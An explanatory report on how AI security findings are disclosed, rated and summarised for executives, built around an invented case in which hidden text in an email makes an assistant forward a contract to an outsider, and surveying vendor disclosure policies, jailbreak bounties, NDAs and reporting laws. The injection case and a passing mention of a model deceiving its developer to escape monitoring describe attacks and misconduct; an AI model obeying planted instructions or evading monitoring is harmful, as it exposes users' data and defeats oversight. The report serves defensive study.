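# Disclosing and reporting AI security findings: severity, wording and executive decisions

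## How a security finding reaches the people who decide

Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would. The term comes from American war games, which set blue teams against red enemies. Computer security adopted it for exercises in which skilled hackers try to break into a particular network. In artificial intelligence (AI), the meaning is looser. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, many people use "AI red team" to mean a group of testers who try to get a model to produce output that its developer does not want. Some teams also attack whole products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft's AI red team, established in 2018, had covered more than 100 products by October 2024.

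A red-team finding is a weakness that testers have demonstrated in a system. Someone has to report it to the developer, who has to judge how severe it is, and sometimes a person who cannot follow the technical detail has to choose between fixing it and launching on time. The testers seldom make that choice or fix the weakness themselves. At Microsoft, for example, they identify risks and product teams develop the remedies. Most people who pass the finding on write a shorter version for a less technical reader.

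### An email assistant forwards a file

This example and its numbers are invented. A software company has built an assistant that reads a customer's email, summarises it, drafts replies and sends attachments. Two hundred customers are trying it out, and the general launch is three weeks away. An outside tester opens a trial account and sends it an email that looks like a supplier's query about an invoice. The email also contains text that a human recipient would not notice, with an instruction to forward the latest contract in the mailbox to an address the tester controls. The tester then asks the assistant for a summary of the day's mail, and the assistant forwards the contract. It does so in 12 of 50 attempts with the same email.

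Real flaws come close to this. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes one that let an outsider's email extract confidential data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, without the victim clicking anything.

Security specialists call this technique prompt injection. An attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, and the system follows them. The weakness it exploits is a vulnerability. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of software flaws, defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows the violation of "an explicit or implicit security policy". In the email case the policy is implicit, since the company never wrote down that strangers may not give the assistant orders, but every customer would assume it.

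People often confuse prompt injection with a jailbreak, which is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) separates the two by the attacker's goal and position. A jailbreaker is typically the user, who types directly to the model to get prohibited content. An attacker who uses indirect prompt injection plants instructions in a web page, email or document that the system later fetches. The categories can overlap because, according to *SoK* (2026), a jailbreak is defined by its goal and target and an injection by how it works. If a customer talked the email assistant into writing a scam letter that its training should have made it refuse, that would be a jailbreak, even though it involved no third party's text and no file left the mailbox.

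### How the flaw differs from an ordinary software bug

Bullwinkel and colleagues write that conventional security flaws, unlike harmful output from AI models, are "usually reproducible, explainable, and straightforward to assess in terms of severity". Much of this contrast also applies to prompt injection, because it involves the same kind of model, whose output varies by chance.

The email flaw appears only some of the time. Suppose an engineer checks the tester's report by sending the message five times. If the true success rate is 24% and the attempts are independent, the probability that all five fail is 0.76⁵, or about 25%, and the engineer could wrongly conclude that the tester had made a mistake. It takes 11 attempts to bring that probability below 5%. The 24% is an attack success rate, the share of attempts in one test that the tester judged successful, and it applies only to one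 message sent to one version of the model. A reworded message might succeed far more or far less often, and testers have little insight into why a particular prompt works.

The flaw also has no clean patch. SQL injection, a similar attack nearly 30 years old, makes text typed into a web form run as a database command. Engineers can prevent it by passing the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that language models have no equivalent fix. A language model takes in one run of text and predicts what comes next, with no inherent line between instructions and data, so prompt injection may never go away entirely. The post recommends limiting what a system can do once an attacker has fooled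 it. It passes on a rule of thumb that an assistant reading a stranger's email should have no more privileges than the stranger. Where the remaining risk is still too great, a language model may be the wrong tool.

In an older paper on machine-learning flaws, CSET warned that patches often fix a flaw only partly and cost money or reduce performance. CSET also judged working exploits more useful as warnings than as viable threats, a view that is harder to maintain after EchoLeak. Defences have improved since that paper. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) recorded falling success rates for prompt injection and described developers layering safeguards so that the failure of one does less damage.

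The invented company has two partial remedies. A filter that looks for hidden instructions is ready now, and in the engineers' own test it cut successful attacks from 12 in 50 to 2 in 50. The assistant could instead ask the customer before it sends any attachment to a new address. The model would be as easy to fool as before, but the theft would be much harder. This confirmation step would take five weeks to build, delaying the launch by two weeks, and would remove some of the convenience the company hopes to sell.

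The last difference is that an AI flaw may involve harmful content rather than unauthorized access. An ordinary security bug lets somebody reach a file, an account or a machine that should be closed to them, as in the email finding. In many jailbreaks, the model writes something it should have refused to write, and the harm lies in the text, though the attacker may not have bypassed any permissions. Rating that harm means deciding what counts as harmful, which Bullwinkel and colleagues call highly subjective, and asking whether the attacker could have found the same text elsewhere.

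Developers may take reports of security flaws and content violations through different channels. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. It found that Google's programme for security reports defines four categories of prompt attack and accepts three, with content violations going to a separate channel. OpenAI has several reporting routes that may cover the same category. A tester whose finding involves both a security flaw and a content violation has to guess where to report it.

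### From the tester's notes to the executive's desk

The tester's notes record all 50 attempts, the wordings that never worked, the model version, the date, and the fact that every test ran in a web browser rather than the phone app. The written report contains less. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to repair a flaw they need the model, its version, the channel the tester used to reach it and the location. Most reporting systems collect only the model's name, or leave the rest to free text. Forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and shorter forms bring in more reports but less useful ones. The invented company uses a short form. The tester includes the clearest of the 12 successes as an illustration and leaves out the failed wordings.

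The tester also adds a catchy name for the flaw and a paragraph on what a criminal could do with it, neither of which was in the notes. A name doesn't make a vulnerability technically more dangerous, as CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* observes, but the attention it draws can force a company to reorder its repairs.

The tester sends the report only to the company. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, means telling the developer first and publishing after a fix or an agreed period. CERT/CC prefers the term to the older "responsible disclosure" because the parties never agreed on what was responsible. Vendors objected to publication before a patch existed, while the people who found the flaws objected to slow patching. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* explains that the reporter suggests a timeline and the two sides negotiate. The agreed period of silence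 is called an embargo. For EchoLeak, the silence lasted about five months. The security firm Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft deployed its fix in May, and the details came out on June 11. Leaks become more likely as an embargo lengthens and more parties join.

The invented tester and company agree that the flaw will become public after 60 days, which is 39 days after the planned launch. That date matters to anyone weighing the launch, but it is in an email between the tester and one member of staff. Recipients of flaw reports told Longpre and colleagues that such information is critical for setting priorities, yet among the forms surveyed, only CERT's and Google's include a question about whether the reporter has published the flaw or is about to.

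An analyst in the company's security team now gives the report a severity rating, a score or label for how serious a flaw is, which the company uses to decide how quickly to act. (The usual scale for software flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System or CVSS, runs from 0 to 10.) To choose a rating, the analyst needs facts that the report lacks, such as whether customers keep sensitive contracts in their mail and whether a criminal would bother with an attack that works one time in four. The rating also depends heavily on the setting. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that the same model carries much more risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps someone write fiction. The analyst assumes that some customers do keep such contracts and that sending email is cheap enough for a criminal to keep trying, and settles on "high". From here on, people see the label without these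 assumptions, and mostly without the success rate of 12 in 50.

The engineers who built the assistant then triage the report, a first sorting by validity and urgency. CERT/CC notes that some reports give too little detail to reproduce the problem, and that others describe problems the vendor already knows about. The first engineer sends the message five times, sees nothing happen and marks the report "could not reproduce". A colleague who has read the tester's count sends it 20 times and gets four forwarded files, which keeps the report from being dismissed. The engineers then add the two remedies, their costs and the filter's result of 2 in 50. But they tried the filter only against the tester's own message. Nobody has checked whether another wording gets through more often, and the report doesn't mention that this is unchecked.

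The company's chief information security officer (CISO) has to fit the matter onto a page with eleven others for the launch meeting, and writes: "High-severity issue in email assistant. Mitigation in place; further control to follow launch." Every word is defensible, but an executive who knows software only as a customer will probably take "mitigation in place" to mean that the problem is gone, as it usually is after an update. According to David C's post, the people who own a risk should know that prompt injection will remain as a residual risk, which no product can fully remove. The CISO knows this but left it out of the summary.

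A system's testing history can mislead in the same direction. CSET warns that people often take a company's red-teaming as assurance that a system is safe, although red-teaming can prove only that a weakness exists, never that there are none.

The executive therefore has to decide from one line whether to launch on time with only the filter or wait two weeks for the confirmation step. That line does not mention the two attempts that got past the filter or the date the tester will publish.

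### Framing, selective reporting and error

Even if the CISO had included every fact, they would still have had to choose the wording, numbers and comparisons used to present them. This choice is called framing, and Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998), in *All Frames Are Not Created Equal*, divided it into three kinds. They argued that earlier studies of positive and negative wording had given mixed results because researchers had been studying different processes under one name.

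Risky-choice framing describes a sure outcome and a gamble either as gains or as losses, which affects how willing readers are to take the risk. Attribute framing describes a single property positively or negatively, which affects how readers evaluate the thing that has it. Goal framing stresses either the benefit of acting or the loss from not acting, which affects how persuasive the message is. Assuming, for illustration, that the company holds 60 advance orders, the pairs for the email assistant might read as follows.

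| Kind of framing | One wording | The other wording |
|---|---|---|
| Risky-choice | If we delay, we keep 40 of 60 orders. If we launch, there is a two-thirds chance of keeping all 60 and a one-third chance of keeping none. | If we delay, we lose 20 of 60 orders. If we launch, there is a one-third chance of losing all 60 and a two-thirds chance of losing none. |
| Attribute | With the filter, the assistant ignored the hidden instruction in 48 of 50 attempts. | With the filter, the assistant obeyed the hidden instruction in 2 of 50 attempts. |
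| Goal | If we add the confirmation step, we protect customers' files. | If we do not add the confirmation step, we leave customers' files exposed. |

The expected number of orders is 40 for either option, however the CISO words it. Yet readers typically prefer the sure option when outcomes are described as gains and the gamble when they are described as losses, according to *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023). If this effect applies here, a CISO who describes losses to convey urgency would nudge the executive towards the launch. It may not apply to security findings, because the experiments used problems about gambling, health, business and social life.

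Sher and McKenzie argue in *Framing Effects and Rationality* that responding to wording can be rational, at least for attribute framing, because writers do not choose between equivalent phrases at random. Suppose a CISO writes "ignored in 48 of 50" 80% of the time when privately thinking a flaw tolerable and 30% of the time when thinking it intolerable, and otherwise writes "obeyed in 2 of 50". An executive who starts at even odds and reads the first phrase should put the probability that the CISO thinks the flaw tolerable at 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3), or about 73%. After reading the second phrase, the executive should put it at 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.7), or about 22%. So the two phrases, though logically equivalent, give the executive different evidence about what the CISO believes.

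Kühberger also distinguishes these three kinds from emphasis framing, in which a writer stresses some considerations over others. For example, one speaker may present aid to the poor as a humanitarian act and another as government spending. The CISO could likewise present the finding as a privacy problem or as a two-week delay. Neither description follows from the other, so a reader who responds differently to them is not being inconsistent.

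Emphasis can become selective reporting, which leaves out facts that readers cannot work out for themselves. Readers can get 2 of 50 from 48 of 50, but they cannot tell from "ignored in 96% of attempts" that there were 50 attempts, or that the engineers tried only one message. Selective reporting could produce two quite different summaries of the public record of EchoLeak. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10, and told customers they did not need to take any action, as TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reported. The entry in GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database, includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that lists the technical impact as "total" and exploitation as "none". One writer could truthfully report a critical flaw with total impact, and another a flaw that no attacker was known to have used and that Microsoft had already fixed.

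An error replaces a true fact with a false one. If the CISO's line read "assistant leaked a customer's contract", it would describe a vulnerability as an incident, which Longpre and colleagues define as a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or policy violations. The only contract that left a mailbox was a dummy the tester had put there. Calling the vulnerability "fixed" would also be an error, because 2 of 50 attempts still got past the filter.

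## What disclosure policies for AI systems say

The invented tester and the email company settled on 60 days by negotiating. In ordinary software, they would have started from norms that researchers and vendors developed over decades of argument about who should learn of a flaw and when. AI developers apply those norms unevenly. Many accept reports of stolen data on terms familiar to software researchers, but a researcher who finds a jailbreak may have nowhere to report it, or may have to sign a confidentiality agreement first.

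### Deadlines in ordinary software

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say they would like AI companies to copy the system run by CERT/CC. By their account, CERT/CC has acted as a go-between since 1988. It takes in reports, arranges fixes with every affected vendor and publishes an advisory once the fixes are out, so no single vendor can bury a finding. Rich Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks, which are single techniques that work across a wide range of blocked requests. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for their developers.

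The best-known deadline comes from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software. Under its 2021 *90+30 policy*, a vendor had 90 days to release a patch, and users then had 30 days to install it before the team published the details. If the vendor released a patch on day 47, the team published the details on day 77. If the vendor had released nothing by day 90, the team published them that day, although a vendor that had nearly finished could ask for up to 14 more days. When attackers were already using the flaw, the vendor had seven days instead of 90.

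In July 2025 Project Zero began to give notice earlier. About a week after filing a report, it would publish the vendor's name, the product, the filing date and the date the deadline expired, with no technical detail (Willis, 2025). The company that sells a phone often didn't write the faulty component in it and may not know that a fix exists, so the early notice prompts it to ask. This approach also lets researchers disclose that a flaw exists before they explain how it works. Some of the AI programmes described below keep both secret.

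On 13 November 2026 Project Zero stopped waiting an extra 30 days after a patch before publishing a flaw's details. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, argued that attackers with language models can now work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, so withholding the details for a month hides very little. The team also finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and it can no longer negotiate with each vendor over whether a bug is fixed. It will publish after 90 days whether or not a patch exists, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). The limit falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028.

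Vendors had objected that a sudden change would expose unfixed bugs to attackers. They also feared having to fix Project Zero's findings before more serious ones from other sources. The gradual schedule partly addresses the first objection but not the second, because a vendor's severity rating will not change the disclosure date.

AI developers have also started to find flaws in other people's software, and have had to set their own disclosure deadlines. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic aims to publish critical and high-severity flaws after 30 days and all others after 45, or sooner if a patch appears. The 30- and 45-day deadlines apply to reports it makes from 1 January 2027, and until then the deadline is 90 days. Anthropic generally withholds full technical details for 30 days after the patch. If it disagrees with a maintainer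 about severity, it generally accepts the maintainer's view, so a maintainer who rates a flaw "medium" instead of "high" gains 15 days. Project Zero avoids this by ignoring severity. Its reason, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*, is that severity does not affect how likely attackers are to find a flaw.

OpenAI commits to no disclosure deadline. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), it usually publishes only with the vendor's consent, though it may go ahead if attackers are using the flaw or the vendor doesn't respond. In *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), OpenAI explained that it expected its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which might take longer to fix. Anthropic and Project Zero also expected many more bugs, but they shortened their deadlines because a bug that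 one model can find can also be found by another, and every extra week gives an attacker time to find it. OpenAI wrote its policy more than a year before the other two shortened theirs, so it had to predict conditions that they could observe.

All three policies assume that a vendor can eventually fix the flaw, but the email assistant's flaw may never be fixed. The assistant's filter stops 48 of 50 attempts with one message, and the tester and the company could spend the whole 60 days arguing about whether that counts as a fix.

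### What 264 AI vendors publish

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined how AI companies treat reports from outsiders. They took 264 vendors from product lists kept by Gartner, a market research firm, and searched for each vendor's policy on websites and bug-bounty platforms, which host schemes that pay for valid reports. They sorted the contents of 168 documents into 15 elements, such as which products a researcher may test and how soon the vendor promises to answer. The study was presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2026, and its policy data run to August 2025.

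Of the 264 vendors, 64% had some channel for reports. Forty per cent paid rewards, 16% accepted reports without paying, and the rest of that group offered little more than an email address. Only 18% of all vendors mentioned AI flaws, compared with 48% of companies that make the underlying models.

Piao and colleagues group the vendors by three approaches. They call 46 vendors "proactive" because they tell researchers what to do with an AI flaw. Nine of the 46, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, encourage such reports and explain what they want. Another 29, including Amazon and Apple, add AI products or AI flaws to their existing lists. The remaining eight, including OpenAI, exclude AI issues from their reward schemes but give another address for reporting them.

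The 115 "silent" vendors have a policy for ordinary flaws that doesn't mention AI. Of the 103 "restrictive" vendors, only seven, including Tripadvisor, explicitly refused AI reports. The researchers found no channel for any kind of report at the other 96, some of which may be young companies that haven't yet published a contact address. A summary stating that 39% of AI vendors take a restrictive approach would therefore match the paper but mislead almost anyone who hadn't read it.

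A company's policy is also weak evidence of how it handles reports. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, is in the silent group, yet it has patched a flaw that let attackers run code through prompt injection. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, publishes an address for reporting problems with its models, but Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply after reporting a dangerous jailbreak. Ten vendors run private bounty programmes whose terms outsiders can't see, and the researchers did not examine the companies' own red teaming. The 18% is therefore the share of vendors that tell researchers in advance that AI flaws count, and the share that would fix one could be higher or lower.

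The policies that do list AI flaws treat them very differently depending on the name.

| Flaw, as the policy names it | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Getting round authorization | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
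| Hallucination (confident false output) | 1 | 6 |

The email finding fits two of these rows. Four of the 14 policies would exclude it if the tester called it "prompt injection", but none excludes it if the tester writes that an outsider can obtain a customer's contracts. The numbers are small, and a sensible analyst would look past the label, but a researcher loses nothing by leading with the access an attacker gains. Piao and colleagues also find that vendors in their sample accept flaws most readily when the policy defines them by the security property that the attacker breaks.

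The researchers also compared the policies with a public database of 1,130 AI incidents, about 320 of which involved vendors in the sample, and with 359 papers on AI security and safety from four security conferences. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents linked to the vendors, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such content. The papers, like the policies, concentrated on technical attacks. The policies also lagged behind the research. Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor stated that it accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023.

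Part of the mismatch comes from how the records were made. The incident database depends heavily on news reports, and journalists can spot an offensive chatbot reply much more easily than a quiet data theft. Security conferences favor technical attacks. A vendor that updated its policy late may already have been accepting such reports under its general terms, as Piao and colleagues acknowledge.

### Why vendors turn jailbreaks away

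The phrase in the paper's title comes from Google, which tells researchers that abuse risks "are often inherent to product features". OpenAI has argued that problems with a model's behaviour "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Their reasoning is that a bounty pays for a fault that an engineer can find and repair, but a model uses the same ability to write persuasive emails and persuasive scam emails, so no engineer can remove one and keep the other. Piao and colleagues make a comparison that favours the vendors on this point, noting that nobody expects a spelling checker to refuse to correct an abusive letter.

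This argument is mostly right about repair, but it doesn't explain which reports vendors accept. Prompt injection has no complete repair either, yet most policies that mention it accept reports of it. Google's other argument to researchers, that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, explains more. The user of a jailbreak gets what they asked for, whereas in the email attack a customer loses a contract to a stranger.

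A jailbreak that only makes a chatbot swear can reasonably be ignored because it affects no one outside the session, but one that helps someone build a weapon puts other people at risk. OpenAI's bounties seem to reflect this distinction. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems that excludes jailbreaks, giving as examples those that produce rude language or facts anyone could find with a search engine. It runs private bounties for jailbreaks that extract dangerous biological information.

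Barton-Cooper and Gleave also dispute the claim that fixes must take years, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Piao and colleagues ask for less. They argue that vendors should have a dedicated way to receive reports of harmful content and should track the trends, but not that bounties should cover such reports.

Under another condition, OpenAI's public bounty covers prompt injection that hijacks a victim's AI agent only if the attack works at least 50% of the time. The invented tester's email worked in 12 of 50 attempts, or 24%, so it would not qualify. Yet if the rate held and the attempts were independent, an attacker who sent the email to ten customers would have about a 94% chance of stealing at least one file. A threshold like this saves the people who check reports from chasing flaws they can't reproduce, and five vendors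 in the study by Piao and colleagues gave unreliable reproduction as a reason for excluding AI flaws. But it also excludes some attacks that a criminal would use. A tester whose attack falls below the threshold has an incentive to keep rewording the message until it passes 50%, and to report only that version.

### What researchers have to sign

OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for serious biology jailbreaks and require confidentiality. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned its biology bounty into a continuing private programme and raised the top reward from $25,000 to $50,000. Accepted applicants sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak that extracts detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions. Anthropic grades the answers against a private rubric.

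Participants in Anthropic's programme may disclose that the programme exists and that they belong to it. They may not disclose any jailbreak without the company's consent, even one that Anthropic has already fixed. They also may not discuss the question set or the classifiers, which are the filters that block dangerous requests and answers.

Anthropic treats cyberattacks differently. When it published a draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks in 2026, it also opened a channel for reporting them in its model Claude Fable 5. The US government had been pressuring Anthropic over that model's safeguards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who have set out the channel's terms, consider it much more open than usual.

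| Jailbreak programme | Who may submit | What the researcher may publish | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology | Applicants whom OpenAI accepts | No prompts, outputs or findings | $50,000 |
| Anthropic, biology | Applicants whom Anthropic accepts | Only that the programme exists and that they take part, unless Anthropic consents to more | $35,000 |
| Anthropic, cyber (Claude Fable 5) | Anyone | The finding, after agreeing the timing with Anthropic | None |

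Someone who finds another kind of jailbreak has to report it by email. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) excludes red-teaming of its models but invites people to email reports of jailbreaks to one address. The terms that Anthropic published for its main bounty in May 2026 exclude jailbreaks and give a different address for reporting them.

For ordinary security flaws in its own systems, Anthropic supports a researcher's right to publish but asks to coordinate the timing. It asks the researcher to wait for written confirmation and sets no latest date for publication, whereas it gives the maintainers of other people's software 30 days to deal with a serious flaw. Its policy leaves researchers free to report the same weakness to other companies, which matters a great deal when many products share similar flaws.

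Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Google points users to the feedback buttons inside its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these buttons, they could mark a single answer as unsafe but could not describe the method that produced it, and they received no acknowledgement.

According to *Expanding Transparency*, Google will start automatically publishing reports that researchers submit from December 2026 and that earn $10,000 or more. It will publish each report at least 30 days after the flaw is fixed. Jailbreaks fall outside the disclosure programmes, so the new archive is unlikely to contain any.

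Many policies also include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal or account action against researchers who act in good faith. Piao and colleagues found that 67% of the policies that mention AI include one, compared with 18% of the others. The protections vary. Anthropic promises not to take legal action but doesn't mention closing a researcher's account, and it alone decides whether the researcher acted in good faith. The promise covers research that follows the policy, and the policy excludes testing of models, so someone who emails a jailbreak at Anthropic's invitation can't be sure of being covered. Barton-Cooper and Gleave raise the same worry about the industry in general, since trying to get harmful output usually breaks a developer's usage rules.

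### Whether the secrecy is justified

There are serious reasons to keep jailbreaks secret. Exploiting a software bug usually takes some skill, but a jailbreak can be a paragraph of text that anyone can paste into a chat window. A universal jailbreak works on many kinds of request that the model would normally refuse. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that posting a powerful jailbreak before the developer has fixed it would be dangerous.

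Some of the danger of publishing a finding remains after the fix. A partial fix may block the published wording but miss a close variant, and the same method may still work on another company's model. Anthropic's list of biology questions would be useful to a malicious reader at any time.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that a time limit would deal with most of this. Under the older convention, an embargo lasted a few months, and the researcher could still privately warn other affected companies. The biology agreements have no end date and leave it unclear whether a researcher whose jailbreak works on two companies' models may tell the second company. Secrecy then makes the public less safe, because only one developer knows about the flaw.

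The proposed remedy is a narrower agreement that would require researchers to keep the full prompts and harmful outputs confidential. They could still describe the finding in general terms after a fix or an agreed period, and could notify governments and other affected developers. Project Zero similarly names the product in its early notice but withholds the details of the bug.

They also argue that the current agreements protect companies' reputations more than the public, because the terms are so broad that Anthropic's cover even jailbreaks it has fixed. They contrast Anthropic's closed biology programme with its open cyber channel and attribute the difference to outside pressure on the company. The difference may have another explanation. When Anthropic introduced the cyber channel, it noted the security community's long-held view that defenders gain more from published vulnerabilities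 than attackers do. A population can't be protected from a pathogen the way a company can patch its servers after reading about a software flaw, so a developer could reasonably be stricter about biology for reasons unrelated to its reputation. That would justify hiding prompts and answers, but it doesn't obviously justify forbidding a researcher to mention, two years later, that a jailbreak existed and that the company fixed it.

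Strict terms may also drive researchers away. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite hostile comments on Hacker News, a technology forum, about OpenAI's biology bounty, including one from a reader who was interested in this kind of work but thought an NDA was a lot to ask. They also report that many jailbreakers simply publish on X. Forum comments can't show how many skilled testers stay away. Both also have a stake in the question because they find jailbreaks and want to be able to write about them, though the developers who draft the agreements have at least as large a stake.

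In May 2026 Anthropic relaxed the confidentiality rules for Project Glasswing, in which partner organisations use its models to look for software flaws. Quartz (2026) reported that the change came amid pressure from lawmakers, including Josh Gottheimer, who had written to Anthropic's chief executive that no organisation should be "contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks. Anthropic's spokesperson said partners could now share key information outside the programme.

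### A common form and a common destination

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes three changes to make reporting less dependent on each company's terms: a standard report form, disclosure programmes with broad scope and a safe harbour, and a system for passing a report to everyone it affects.

Their form starts with facts a developer needs to find the problem: the system and its version, a session identifier, the time the flaw appeared and any other software involved. The researcher then describes the flaw, how to reproduce it, and which policy or reasonable expectation it violates. The researcher also estimates how severe the flaw is, how often it might appear and whom it could affect. Further fields depend on the type of report. Reports of a harmful event describe the harm, reports of a vulnerability include a working demonstration, and reports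 of a general hazard include test materials and a statistical argument that the problem is real.

This form has a place for much of what the invented tester left out of the report. It has a field for the model version, and the tester could give the count of 12 in 50 in answer to the question about frequency. The tester would also have to explain why forwarding a contract to a stranger is a violation when the company never wrote a rule against it. But the form takes more work to fill in than a text box, and the FLARE-AI study found that longer forms bring in fewer reports.

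FLARE-AI, released in 2026, is also a tool for sending reports. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, it routes vulnerability submissions directly into CERT/CC's coordination process. No AI developer controls CERT/CC, which has long experience of dealing with several vendors at once.

Where a report goes matters most when one company builds on another's model. If the email company rents its model from a large developer, the tester may not know which company should get the report, or even that two are involved. Piao and colleagues recommend that application vendors either forward such reports or tell researchers which model they use and where to send reports. FLARE-AI could save the tester from having to guess, but it relies on developers to take part voluntarily, and CERT/CC can't make them act.

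Barton-Cooper and Gleave want to build on this with a clearinghouse for jailbreaks. An independent body would check who is submitting, grade each report against a shared rubric, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government agencies under a limited embargo. It would later help researchers publish, pay them from a fund that the developers finance, and release figures on how often jailbreaks occur and how long fixes take.

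Such figures would replace a lot of guesswork. The plan would also put unfixed jailbreaks in one place, creating a tempting target, and the body would depend on funding from the companies whose flaws it graded. The plan includes secure accreditation for people who submit, which deals with part of the first problem. It has less on the second, beyond the aim that no single vendor should control the standard.

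### Reporting duties in law

The policies described so far are voluntary. OpenAI, for example, reserves the right to depart from its own outbound policy. Some governments now set legal deadlines, but the laws require developers or manufacturers to report certain events to the authorities. They do little for a researcher who wants an answer from a developer.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | What triggers a report | Deadline |
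|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | A critical safety incident involving a frontier model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | A critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU, Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties in force since 11 September 2026 | A flaw in a digital product that attackers are actively exploiting, or a severe security incident | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report later |

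California's law applies to developers of the largest models, who report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These include injuries or deaths caused by the theft of a model or the loss of control over one. An incident also counts if a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. A jailbreak demonstrated by an outside tester would not normally qualify if it has hurt nobody.

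The European law is closer to ordinary software security. Manufacturers report to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the final report on an exploited flaw is due 14 days after a fix becomes available. The law covers products more than purely online services, so many AI chatbots may fall outside it.

The hypothetical email company would probably have no duty under any of the three. It isn't a frontier developer, and the only person to exploit its flaw was a tester who stole a dummy contract from a trial account. If a criminal used the same message on a real customer the next day, the European reporting deadline might start to run, depending on how the company sells its assistant.

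Deadlines that run from discovery can also discourage developers from looking for incidents. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that developers who document their models' risks may be creating evidence for future negligence claims, which gives them a reason to leave jailbreak reports unanswered. A duty to report known incidents adds to that incentive unless the law also penalises companies for failing to look.

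A US executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for a vulnerability clearinghouse. A clearinghouse receives reports, but it does not by itself oblige companies to submit them or to fix the problems they describe. Two months after the order, Barton-Cooper and Gleave were still calling for a clearinghouse that would accept jailbreaks, and they cited FLARE-AI as an early step towards one.

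## What an attack success rate tells a reader

One set of test results can yield several correct success rates for the same attack, and the highest can be sixty times the lowest. The 50% threshold in OpenAI's public bounty treats the success rate as a single number.

### Six successes in 600 attempts

Suppose the invented email company hires a testing firm to attack its assistant with the new filter switched on. The firm writes 20 scenarios, each pairing an ordinary task, such as summarising the day's mail, with a hidden instruction that a thief might plant. It runs each scenario 30 times, for a total of 600 attempts. Six succeed, two in each of three scenarios.

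The firm could report that 1% of attempts succeeded. With so few successes, luck matters a lot, and the 95% confidence interval (the range of true rates reasonably consistent with the result) runs from about 0.5% to 2.2%. The firm could also report that the attack worked in 15% of scenarios, or estimate how likely a persistent attacker is to get in. If each attempt has a 1% chance and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 100 times succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Given the uncertainty in the 1%, that figure could be anything from just under 40% to about 90%.

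| Figure | What it estimates | A decision it suits |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of attempts | How often a single message works | Predicting the damage from a mass mailing, or checking whether a new filter beats the old one on the same test |
| 15% of scenarios | How much of what was tested breaks within 30 tries | Choosing which features to repair or switch off before launch |
| 63% within 100 attempts | How often a persistent attacker gets in at least once | Deciding whether to limit repeated attempts or delay the launch for the confirmation step |

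If an attack succeeds 1% of the time, a criminal who sends one message to each of 10,000 customers should expect about 100 thefts. The 1% figure describes that threat well, but it understates the risk to a customer whose competitor wants one particular contract and can keep trying for a month. It is also the figure most likely to appear on a CISO's summary page, and it sounds the safest.

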